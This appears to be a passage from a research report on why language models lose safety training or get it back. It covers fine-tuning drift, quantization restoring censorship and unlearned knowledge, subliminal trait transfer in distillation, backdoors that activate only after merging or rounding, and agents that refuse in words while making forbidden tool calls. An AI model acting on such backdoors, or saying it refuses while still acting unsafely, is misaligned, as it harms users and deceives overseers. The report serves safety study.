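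The proof also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent and that their probabilities all follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, called a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as the main weakness of their theory. The first seems at least as doubtful, since it means that the content of the new examples has no bearing on the safety data. A theory in which only the amount of data matters can't explain why, in Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 kept almost all of its refusals after training on ORCA but not after training on Alpaca, which is similarly large.

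The experiments in the paper are more persuasive than the theorem. In one set, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Their better starting scores would explain the faster fall, but not the worse final scores. The early fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts.

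The researchers saw the same pattern when they reversed the order, teaching a model to write negative film reviews and then positive ones, so safety training is probably not especially fragile. But in all of these tests, the second round of training was designed to contradict the first. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the pharmacy chain's case, in which the new examples have nothing to do with refusing.

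In another experiment, the researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and measured how hard it was to train a later version on an earlier version's answers, and the other way round. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (an error of 0.1719 against 0.1721). Another possible reason is that the later version had already passed through the earlier one's state, which might make those answers easy for it to learn whatever the pretraining data contained.

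### Refusals that return while the edit stays

One way to separate these explanations is to remove a behaviour by a known change to the weights, train the model further, and check whether the behaviour returns and whether the change remains. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this with refusal, using activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction in its internal activity. They built the change into the weights of five chat models, so that the layers wrote the refusal direction only faintly or not at all.

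The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and the rate rose to 61%. For one of the models, SOLAR, the rate fell from 60% to 4%, then rose to 62%.

Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, so repair of the altered weights does not explain why the behaviour returned. Training changed the weights more along the refusal direction than along random directions, but almost none of that change moved them back towards their original values. Across 20 runs, how much of the behaviour returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the direction returned.

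This is evidence against the strong version of the idea that refusal depends on one small part of the model. The models refused again with that part still disabled, just as Llama 2 became unsafe with the important weights frozen in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The recovery is also hard to reconcile with elasticity. Pretrained-only models comply with harmful requests much more often than chat models do, so a pull towards pretraining should have kept refusals low. Instead, the models went back to behaving like the chat model, their immediate predecessor.

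Glass and colleagues favour the explanation that old behaviour remains available and that training can reconnect it by another route. The evidence for this is only moderate, because the OpenOrca dataset itself contains refusals. They estimate that refusals make up only about 0.1% of the examples, but each one directly trains the model to refuse. They did not trace the new route, so they can't say whether the models reused old mechanisms or formed new ones.

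When the researchers instead trained the edited models with reinforcement learning on human preferences, refusals stayed at 7%. That training used different data and encouraged refusals less strongly, so the two methods aren't directly comparable. Still, the result shows that a behaviour can stay suppressed through hundreds of training steps, even though it is still available to the model, if the training does little to encourage it.

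### Which way the weights move

Harmless fine-tuning data rarely calls for harmful answers, so something else has to explain why it brings them back. Wang and colleagues, who tracked the two-stage collapse of Qwen3-8B, measured the direction in which training moves a model. They fine-tuned a copy of the original on harmful examples and recorded the change in its weights, V. For a model in ordinary training, with weights θ₀ at the start and θ_t after t steps, they calculated

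drift = (θ_t − θ₀)·V ÷ |V|

which is how far the model has moved along the harmful direction. If V pointed due north, a model that had moved three steps north and four steps east would have a drift of 3.

The drift rose steadily in all three models they tested, on both Dolly and Alpaca, while safety scores fell. They calculated a similar figure for a safe direction, taken from a copy given extra safety training. It stayed near zero, so harmless training did not noticeably push the models backwards along that direction. As with the steering edits, the models' behaviour changed without a simple reversal in the weights.

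Training on more data increased the drift and lowered the safety score, but not in proportion to the amount of data. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B's final drift was about 8 and its safety score was 3.8. With 50,000 examples, almost 17 times as many, the drift was about 12 and the score was −0.3.

The measure may partly reflect fine-tuning in general. The researchers used imitation training both to make the harmful copy and to do the harmless training, but they made the safe copy with a preference method. Any two rounds of imitation training could move a model in a partly shared direction, for instance towards answering at once. Training a third copy to imitate a different set of harmless answers would show how much of the drift is specific to harm.

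Their test of individual examples is stronger evidence. They scored each example by how far a single training step on it would move the model towards the harmful direction rather than the safe one, then trained models on groups of 1,000 examples with similar scores. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71.3% of test requests after training on the highest-scoring group from Dolly, and to 2.6% after training on the lowest-scoring group. Damage fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest in 10 of 12 such comparisons. But sorting the examples with an existing model that rated how safe each one looked worked nearly as well. The average gap between the extreme groups was 43.8 points with those ratings and 49.9 with the training-step scores. The dangerous examples in these collections may therefore be less harmless than they are described as being.

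The timing of the damage also differs between studies. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage to Llama 2's safety came in the first ten training steps, while in Wang and colleagues' work the worst damage often came late. Wang and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters and chose a low learning rate to get smooth curves. If large early steps cause the sudden damage, this gentler training would avoid it, leaving only the slower drift.

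### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations are hard to tell apart if we know only that a model refuses less, but each leads to at least one prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Shallow change | The original and the derivative differ mainly in how they begin an answer. Once a harmful answer is under way, both are about equally likely to continue it. |
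| Small location | Of two derivatives whose weights changed equally overall, the one with more change in the refusal-related part loses more safety. |
| Old activity still usable | A model reverts to whichever predecessor supplies the activity, safe or unsafe, even if many fine-tuned layers follow. |
| Elasticity | With the same safety training and the same later data, the model with more pretraining loses the fix faster. |
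| Harmful drift | Of two equally large harmless datasets, the one whose examples push further along the harmful direction does more damage. |

The predictions about old activity and harmful drift have held up best so far. The elasticity prediction has some support from experiments with contradictory training, but nobody has shown that it holds for ordinary data. The small-location prediction is still open in this form, though the freezing experiment shows that protecting the refusal-related weights isn't enough to keep the fix in place.

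If elasticity were the main cause, the pharmacy chain could do little except train less, since it can't change how much text the base model learned from. If drift is the main cause, replacing a few hundred of its staff questions could help more than cutting the total number. The chain could test this by splitting its data into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half, training a copy of the model on each, and comparing their refusals.

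## Can compressing, copying or merging a model bring flaws along or bring them back?

Compressing a model can bring back a flaw its developer had removed. The clearest case concerns political censorship. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model whose code CrowdStrike tested, also refuses or deflects questions on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it to answer such questions and called the result R1-1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts that had triggered censored replies. Perplexity then tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and concluded that it handled these subjects fully and without bias.

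Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They used a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss, and counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least three of six requests about it. The table shows the lineage from Meta's original model to the compressed one.

| Model | How it was made | Politically sensitive Chinese topics |
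|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta's chat model | Answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | DeepSeek trained Llama on answers from its own, larger R1 | Refuses |
| R1-1776-70B, 16-bit | Perplexity retrained the DeepSeek version | Answers |
| R1-1776-70B, 8-bit | The same model, quantized | Refuses |

The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. When the researchers asked about the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model replied that it could not answer.

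Perplexity's public service behaved like the 8-bit model. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the service ran a quantized version, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

By this report's definitions, the censorship was new when DeepSeek trained Llama, and it returned when someone quantized Perplexity's model. Whether it counts as a flaw depends on whose intentions we use, since DeepSeek may well have wanted it and Perplexity clearly did not.

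The researchers ran the same search on both copies of R1-1776, so quantization probably restored the refusals, but they did not establish how. A short discussion post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, collects some guesses. Perplexity's fix may have been too sensitive to rounding errors, or it may have changed the weights by less than the rounding step. One commenter adds that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantizing could move the weights back towards their original state. That last explanation doesn't fit the 70-billion-weight model, because its weights come from Llama.

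### How rounding can erase a correction

A small change to a weight can disappear when software rounds it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula for quantizing a block of weights to N bits:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign ÷ 2^(N−1)

Δ is the distance between neighbouring levels. In the invented block below, the largest weight is 0.80 in size, so with 4 bits Δ is 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10, and every weight moves to the nearest tenth.

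| Old weight | Old weight in 4 bits | Correction | Corrected weight | Corrected weight in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | none | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| −0.47 | −0.50 | +0.01 | −0.46 | −0.50 |

The second and last columns of numbers are identical. Quantization keeps the large old weights with small errors but erases the corrections, so the quantized model behaves as if it had never received the fix.

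With 8 bits, Δ is 0.80 ÷ 128 = 0.00625, and all three corrections in the table would survive rounding. If rounding alone erased Perplexity's fix, the changes to the weights must have been much smaller than those in the table.

Real corrections also rarely vanish completely. Suppose the old weights lie at random positions between the levels, and the correction moves each one by a tenth of a step. About nine weights in ten then round to the same level as before, while the remaining one moves a whole step, ten times as far as the training moved it. Over many weights the average correction is unchanged, but it is much less even, which could be enough to break a delicate fix.

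Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on models that had "unlearned" news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. With one method, retained knowledge of the novels rose from 13% to about 89%. Quantization clearly brought the flaw back, since rounding errors can't create knowledge of a novel's plot.

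The unlearning methods were vulnerable to rounding because they made only small changes to the model, so that it would forget one thing and keep everything else. Three common unlearning tests used learning rates of at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Less of that knowledge came back, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings. Larger steps make a fix more likely to survive rounding, but also more likely to damage the rest of the model.

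### Do compressed models become more prejudiced?

Biases are harder to classify than deleted novels, because a compressed model can produce a stereotype for several reasons. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three chat models 12,148 questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. A question might describe two people of different ages and ask which was forgetful. The answer choices were the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown", which was always correct.

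The researchers asked every question five times at each level of precision. They then took the questions on which the uncompressed model had never chosen the stereotype and counted how many got at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
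| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Ordinary variation between runs explains little of this, because it would also affect the 8-bit models, whose answers changed on under 1% of the questions. The paper's averages imply that the 3-bit models chose the stereotype about nine times in ten on the questions where their answers changed.

Rath and Maliakkal call this "genuinely new biased behavior", but they also explain it as the return of stereotypes learned in pretraining, after compression damaged the later training that held them back. In this report's terms, the behavior is a new flaw under the first description and a returning flaw under the second. Asking the pretrained-only versions of the three models the same questions would show which description is right, but the study tested only chat models.

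Judging by the paper's averages, a third possibility is that the models mostly started guessing where they had previously answered "unknown". Between full precision and 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers named the other person, so their share must have risen from about 6% to 13%. The two increases are roughly equal, as they would be if the models had picked between the two people at random. Mistral is a partial exception, because its 3-bit version chose the stereotype more often than random guessing among all three answers would.

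Compression seems to have undone one fix, the model's tendency to answer "unknown". The evidence that it also brought back old prejudices is weaker, but a compressed model that guesses about strangers can still harm them.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) also found changes in both directions. It compared ten models with 50 versions quantized to 4 or 8 bits. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the average bias score did not change significantly. The original model's uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as its confident ones. For particular social groups, bias worsened by as much as 18.6% or improved by as much as 14.1%, changes that an average over all groups can hide.

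The usual measure of quality is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text; lower is better. Rath and Maliakkal argue that it misses the damage. At 8 bits, perplexity barely changed. The paper's summary puts the rise at 4 bits below 3% for all three models, but the detailed results give 2.8%, 4.0% and 10.5%. At 3 bits it rose by between 10% and 83%, which a developer should notice. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to bias at moderate compression and only a rough warning at extreme compression. Mistral had the smallest rise at 3 bits but almost three times as many changed answers as Qwen.

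### What happens below three bits

Multiple-choice questions can't show what a model writes when asked to elaborate on a stereotype, so *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) had newer and larger models continue articles that opened with one. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged or corrected the stereotype, or declined to continue the article, in 85.6% of its answers. Gemma-4-31B did so in 63.4%.

Ferrara also calculated how many bits per weight each compressed file stored, because the file names are misleading. Quantization software often keeps the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, and two files labelled "3-bit" held 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. The table gives changes from full precision in percentage points, as judged by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.

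| Model and label | Real bits per weight | Rebuts the stereotype | Endorses the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, "1.75-bit" | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai, 1-bit | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 |

Compression down to four real bits did no clear damage. Below three, every model gave fewer rebuttals, but for different reasons. In 26% and 53% of their answers, the two smallest Qwen files only repeated the opening they had been given. Compression introduced this flaw, and a user would notice it immediately. Gemma and Bonsai still wrote fluently but replaced many of their rebuttals with endorsements.

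Those endorsements may be a returning flaw. A pretrained-only model would probably continue a prejudiced article in the same spirit, because models learn to rebut in later training. Nobody ran the pretrained-only versions to check. Bonsai's bias could instead come from its own training, because its makers trained it from Qwen to work at one bit rather than simply rounding Qwen's weights.

The size of Gemma's loss is also uncertain. A second AI judge, Google's Gemini, measured a 9.8-point fall in rebuttals and a 5.0-point rise in endorsements. But the two judges' results for Bonsai were close. A human annotator who read 80 answers found fewer rebuttals than either judge did, so Ferrara relies on differences rather than absolute rates.

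The pharmacy chain's assistant is compressed to 4 bits, a level that does little damage on average but still changes individual answers. To fit the model onto phones at 2 bits, the chain would need to test open-ended answers as well as refusals. In either case, it should test the compressed file, which Perplexity did not do at first.

### What a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation doesn't require shared weights, so a student model can pick up a flaw only through the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek-R1's censorship is useful for studying this because its censored answers are distinctive and easy to count.

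*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 61.2% in Farsi.

Almost none of R1's censorship carried over to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it using about 800,000 examples. On the same 10,030 prompts, each of the six censored between 0.15% and 0.30%.

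Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of a separate set of questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced R1's stock statements with one fixed refusal sentence, ten examples led the model to censor 98.5%. The model also began to censor other Chinese topics, while its scores in mathematics and science mostly did not fall.

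A flaw therefore passes very easily to a student model when it appears in the training examples. The most likely reason DeepSeek's own distilled models didn't inherit the censorship is that their training examples contained hardly any censored answers. The developers may not have intended this, but a company that distils a model can deliberately search the teacher's answers for unwanted behaviour and remove it before training.

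These figures conflict with Rager and colleagues' results, however. One of the six models is the 70-billion-weight version that Perplexity started from. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored 0.15% of their prompts, whereas Rager and colleagues found that it refused every group of politically sensitive topics they list. Naseh's team used prompts that the full R1 had censored, while Rager's team searched for topics that this model would refuse. A search for refusals will find more of them, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

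The conflict matters for the R1-1776 case because, if DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model hardly censored anything, Perplexity had little to remove from it, and the 8-bit copy's refusals are harder to explain. Running the same prompts on all four models in the lineage, with identical settings, would do much to resolve the conflict.

Naseh and colleagues also sent all 10,030 prompts to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censorship, as one would expect if they did so after the repair. But training the model to stop refusing did not make all its answers accurate. For example, it wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. When an AI judge compared R1-1776's answers with those the researchers had managed to get from the original R1, it rated the original more accurate 58% of the time.

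### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from teacher to student without appearing in the teacher's answers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Searching those answers may therefore not be enough to catch the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue thousands of random number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did, though the effect didn't appear for every animal.

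The effect was stronger with politicians than with animals. A Qwen student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump. Chess moves also passed on preferences, but less effectively than numbers. The preferences are hard to detect in the data, and a simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling one teacher's number lists from an ordinary model's.

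Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different origins, and offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version uses a model whose output f(x) is a single number. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let a little extra training move the teacher's weights by δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·δ, where g(x) lists how quickly the output rises as each weight increases. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

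η (g(x)·δ) g(x)

where η is the learning rate. To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the dot product with δ:

η (g(x)·δ)²

Because a square is never negative, the step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever x is about. Along with the numbers, the student tends to pick up whatever else the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights, its own list of slopes replaces the second g(x), and the square becomes a product of two unrelated numbers, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

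The argument holds only for small changes, and it explains why a shared origin helps but doesn't rule out transfer without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the shared-origin condition with small models whose whole training history is public. The table counts a student as affected if it preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and gives the typical increase in preference among affected students.

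| What teacher and student have in common | Students affected | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining text, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the same design | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared origin, but transfer is far stronger between copies of one model. Sharing only the initial random weights increased transfer much less than sharing a finished model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a compatible explanation, that the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity and that much of this direction is specific to the model.

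Part of the signal is just how often the teacher picks each number. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In one family of models, the artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the effect, but in another they produced only 5% to 36%. A preference for some numbers that is too weak to notice in any single list can add up over thousands of lists.

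Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears when the student's training changes all the weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues found the effect even when training changed all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B and could not say why. For some animals, the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

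Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report that unsafe behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student model in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. They altered a Llama 2 and a Qwen2.5 chat model to different degrees, trained students only on harmless data from these teachers, and tested the students with 100 harmful requests. The unsafe behaviour transferred from both teachers. With Llama, it appeared abruptly once the alteration passed a certain strength.

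### An American student of a Chinese teacher

In 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT tested whether censorship would pass from DeepSeek to an unrelated model during ordinary commercial distillation. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, on financial problems. The company described the test in a forum post by cgorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

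A model may avoid painful subjects in general, so CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 96. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45.45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of the original GPT-OSS model's.

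This is reassuring for a company with a similar task and similar models, but it is a weak test of whether censorship can transfer at all. The two models have different origins, and the training data was small and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. According to a passage of CTGT's write-up quoted in the discussion under the post, the data included 220 training prompts and 181 retained example answers, while the number-list experiments used 10,000 examples per student. Earlier work on subliminal learning would have predicted no transfer, as cgorlla acknowledges.

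CTGT also sells distilled models to regulated businesses, so it has an interest in calming fears about distillation, although it has published its prompts and code. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the work covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over.

An experiment with a Chinese teacher and a student from the same family would reveal more, and CTGT says it plans to try a Qwen student next. Such pairings are probably common, since so many models are derived from Qwen. If the pharmacy chain distilled a large Qwen model into a small one, the two might share training data and methods but not weights. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that any hidden transfer would then be weak. The risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes a model and uses its answers to train another copy of the original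 model.

### Does one bad ingredient spoil a merged model?

Merging acts on the weights directly, so the simplest case is easy to work out. If two models descend from the same weights θ₀ and further training changed them by a and b, their average is

θ₀ + (a + b) ÷ 2

Averaging two models halves each model's changes. If one model contains a backdoor and the other does not, the merged model gets the backdoor at half strength, which may be too weak to work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues in which averaging removed backdoors without requiring knowledge of how the attacker had planted them.

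Averaging weakens fixes in the same way. When only one of the two models has been trained to refuse harmful requests, averaging halves the weight changes from that training. Developers have responded with more selective methods, such as SafeMERGE, which merges models only in chosen layers to preserve safety training.

Merging combines models' weights arithmetically, but behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Two models that each refuse harmful requests can produce a merged model that complies. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, in which the researchers altered models before merging them. Each altered model looked about as safe as an unaltered one. After merging, the share of harmful responses rose from a baseline of 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. The highest figure is the worst result from a deliberate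 attack, so it doesn't show what usually happens when models are merged.

An attacker may need to control only one of the models being merged to plant a backdoor in the result. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive in the model that carries it until someone merges that model with harmless ones. The merged model then gives harmful answers when the trigger appears. According to the paper, the altered model's safety is so fragile that the weight changes caused by merging are enough to break it.

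So an ordinary backdoor may well fade in a merge, while one designed for merging can compromise the merged model, and tests of the separate models would miss it. Tests done before quantization can also miss a backdoor. The 2023 paper mentioned in the discussion of R1-1776 describes a model whose backdoor became active only after 8-bit rounding. For people who download a compressed or merged copy, a clean test of the original laboratory's release is weak evidence about the file they run.

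## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse when it has tools?

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat often carries out a similar one when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found that between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action when the model could act. Some newer models do far better, at least when the request is obviously wrong.

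If a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out when it has tools, its safety training probably never fully covered actions. Adding tools doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot have removed that training. If the gap in training is the cause, the system inherited the flaw from the model, and anyone who gave the same model the same tools would have the same problem.

### How a tool call works

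An agent's model only writes text, and the surrounding program carries out the actions. Before the conversation starts, the program gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. To email a customer that her prescription is ready, the pharmacy assistant writes a structured block that names the email tool and fills in the address and message. After the program returns the result, the model can make another tool call or reply to the employee.

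The program acts on the structured tool call and ignores any text around it. If the model writes an apology and a call to send an email in the same turn, the program still sends the email.

Safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with written refusals. At least in Llama 2, it mainly affects the first few words of a reply. The same weights also produce tool calls, but a tool call starts with a formatting marker or the name of a tool, where safety training may have had little effect. Developers also teach models to use tools by training them on examples in which making the call is usually right.

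### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. The first version in each group is a plain chat message. The second gives the model five tools for the field, such as one that retrieves patient records, and asks it to use them. The third is the same as the second but adds jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the prompts are harmful, so each model is tested on 384 harmful groups.

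The researchers wrote 20 rules, one per tool, that flag forbidden actions such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. A program applied the rules, so no judge had to interpret the calls. The rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, too few for false alarms to explain the results. The main measure is

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat whose tool version led to an unsafe call ÷ all requests refused in chat

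Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
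| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R's low divergence is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

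A model's refusal in chat is still some evidence that it will act more safely on the same request when it has tools. All five models acted unsafely less often on requests they had refused in chat, although the difference was sometimes small. The published figures imply that Qwen made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of those it had not. For Llama, the figures are 23% and 48%.

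Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, from 63% to 39% in Qwen, and only from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activity that tracks whether it will refuse. Activity along this direction was weaker when the models had tools, except in Llama. In all five models, runs with unsafe calls tended to have weaker activity. In a random pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time.

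Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, which made few to begin with, but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. It did this mostly by stopping the models from calling any tool. Between 80% and 96% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. It may also be the wrong direction for Qwen and Gemma, because removing it made them refuse more often in chat, when it should have made them refuse less.

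The study's main weakness is that the wording of the prompts changed along with the access to tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name specific ones, and a model might respond differently to that wording alone. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Separating tools from wording

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the wording problem by keeping each harmful request the same and varying only the instructions around it. It tested eight models with published weights. The table shows refusal rates for the two models whose rates dropped most and the two whose rates dropped least.

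| Model | Plain chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model to act as an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the instructions asked for a reply in words. Access to tools therefore affects refusals separately from the wording of the request. Also telling the model to use the tools brought the total drop to between 15.5 and 84.4 points. The sizes of these drops are less certain, because an AI judge read the chat replies, while in the tool conditions a program checked whether the model had called the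 relevant tool.

The models still recognised harm when they had tools, since a classifier trained on their internal activity in chat could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But with tools, the models refused only when this signal of harm was much stronger than it needed to be in chat. This fits the earlier finding that recognising a harmful request and refusing it depend on separate directions in a model's internal activity. Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. An automated jailbreak search defeated 92% of Qwen3 32B's refusals within its budget when the model had tools, and 8% in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell which stage of training causes the difference.

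### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse a request in words and still make a forbidden tool call in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs and found this behavior in all six. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79.3%) in which it refused in words. The figure for Claude was 7.2%. Instructions that stressed safety made the behavior less common, but 219 cases remained across the six models.

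Some of these cases may be milder than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the calls had finished, and in most fields they treated any call to a tool that opens sensitive data as forbidden. A model could have breached privacy by opening a record, but then seen what it contained and declined to pass it on to the user.

Claude's overall advantage also came largely from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

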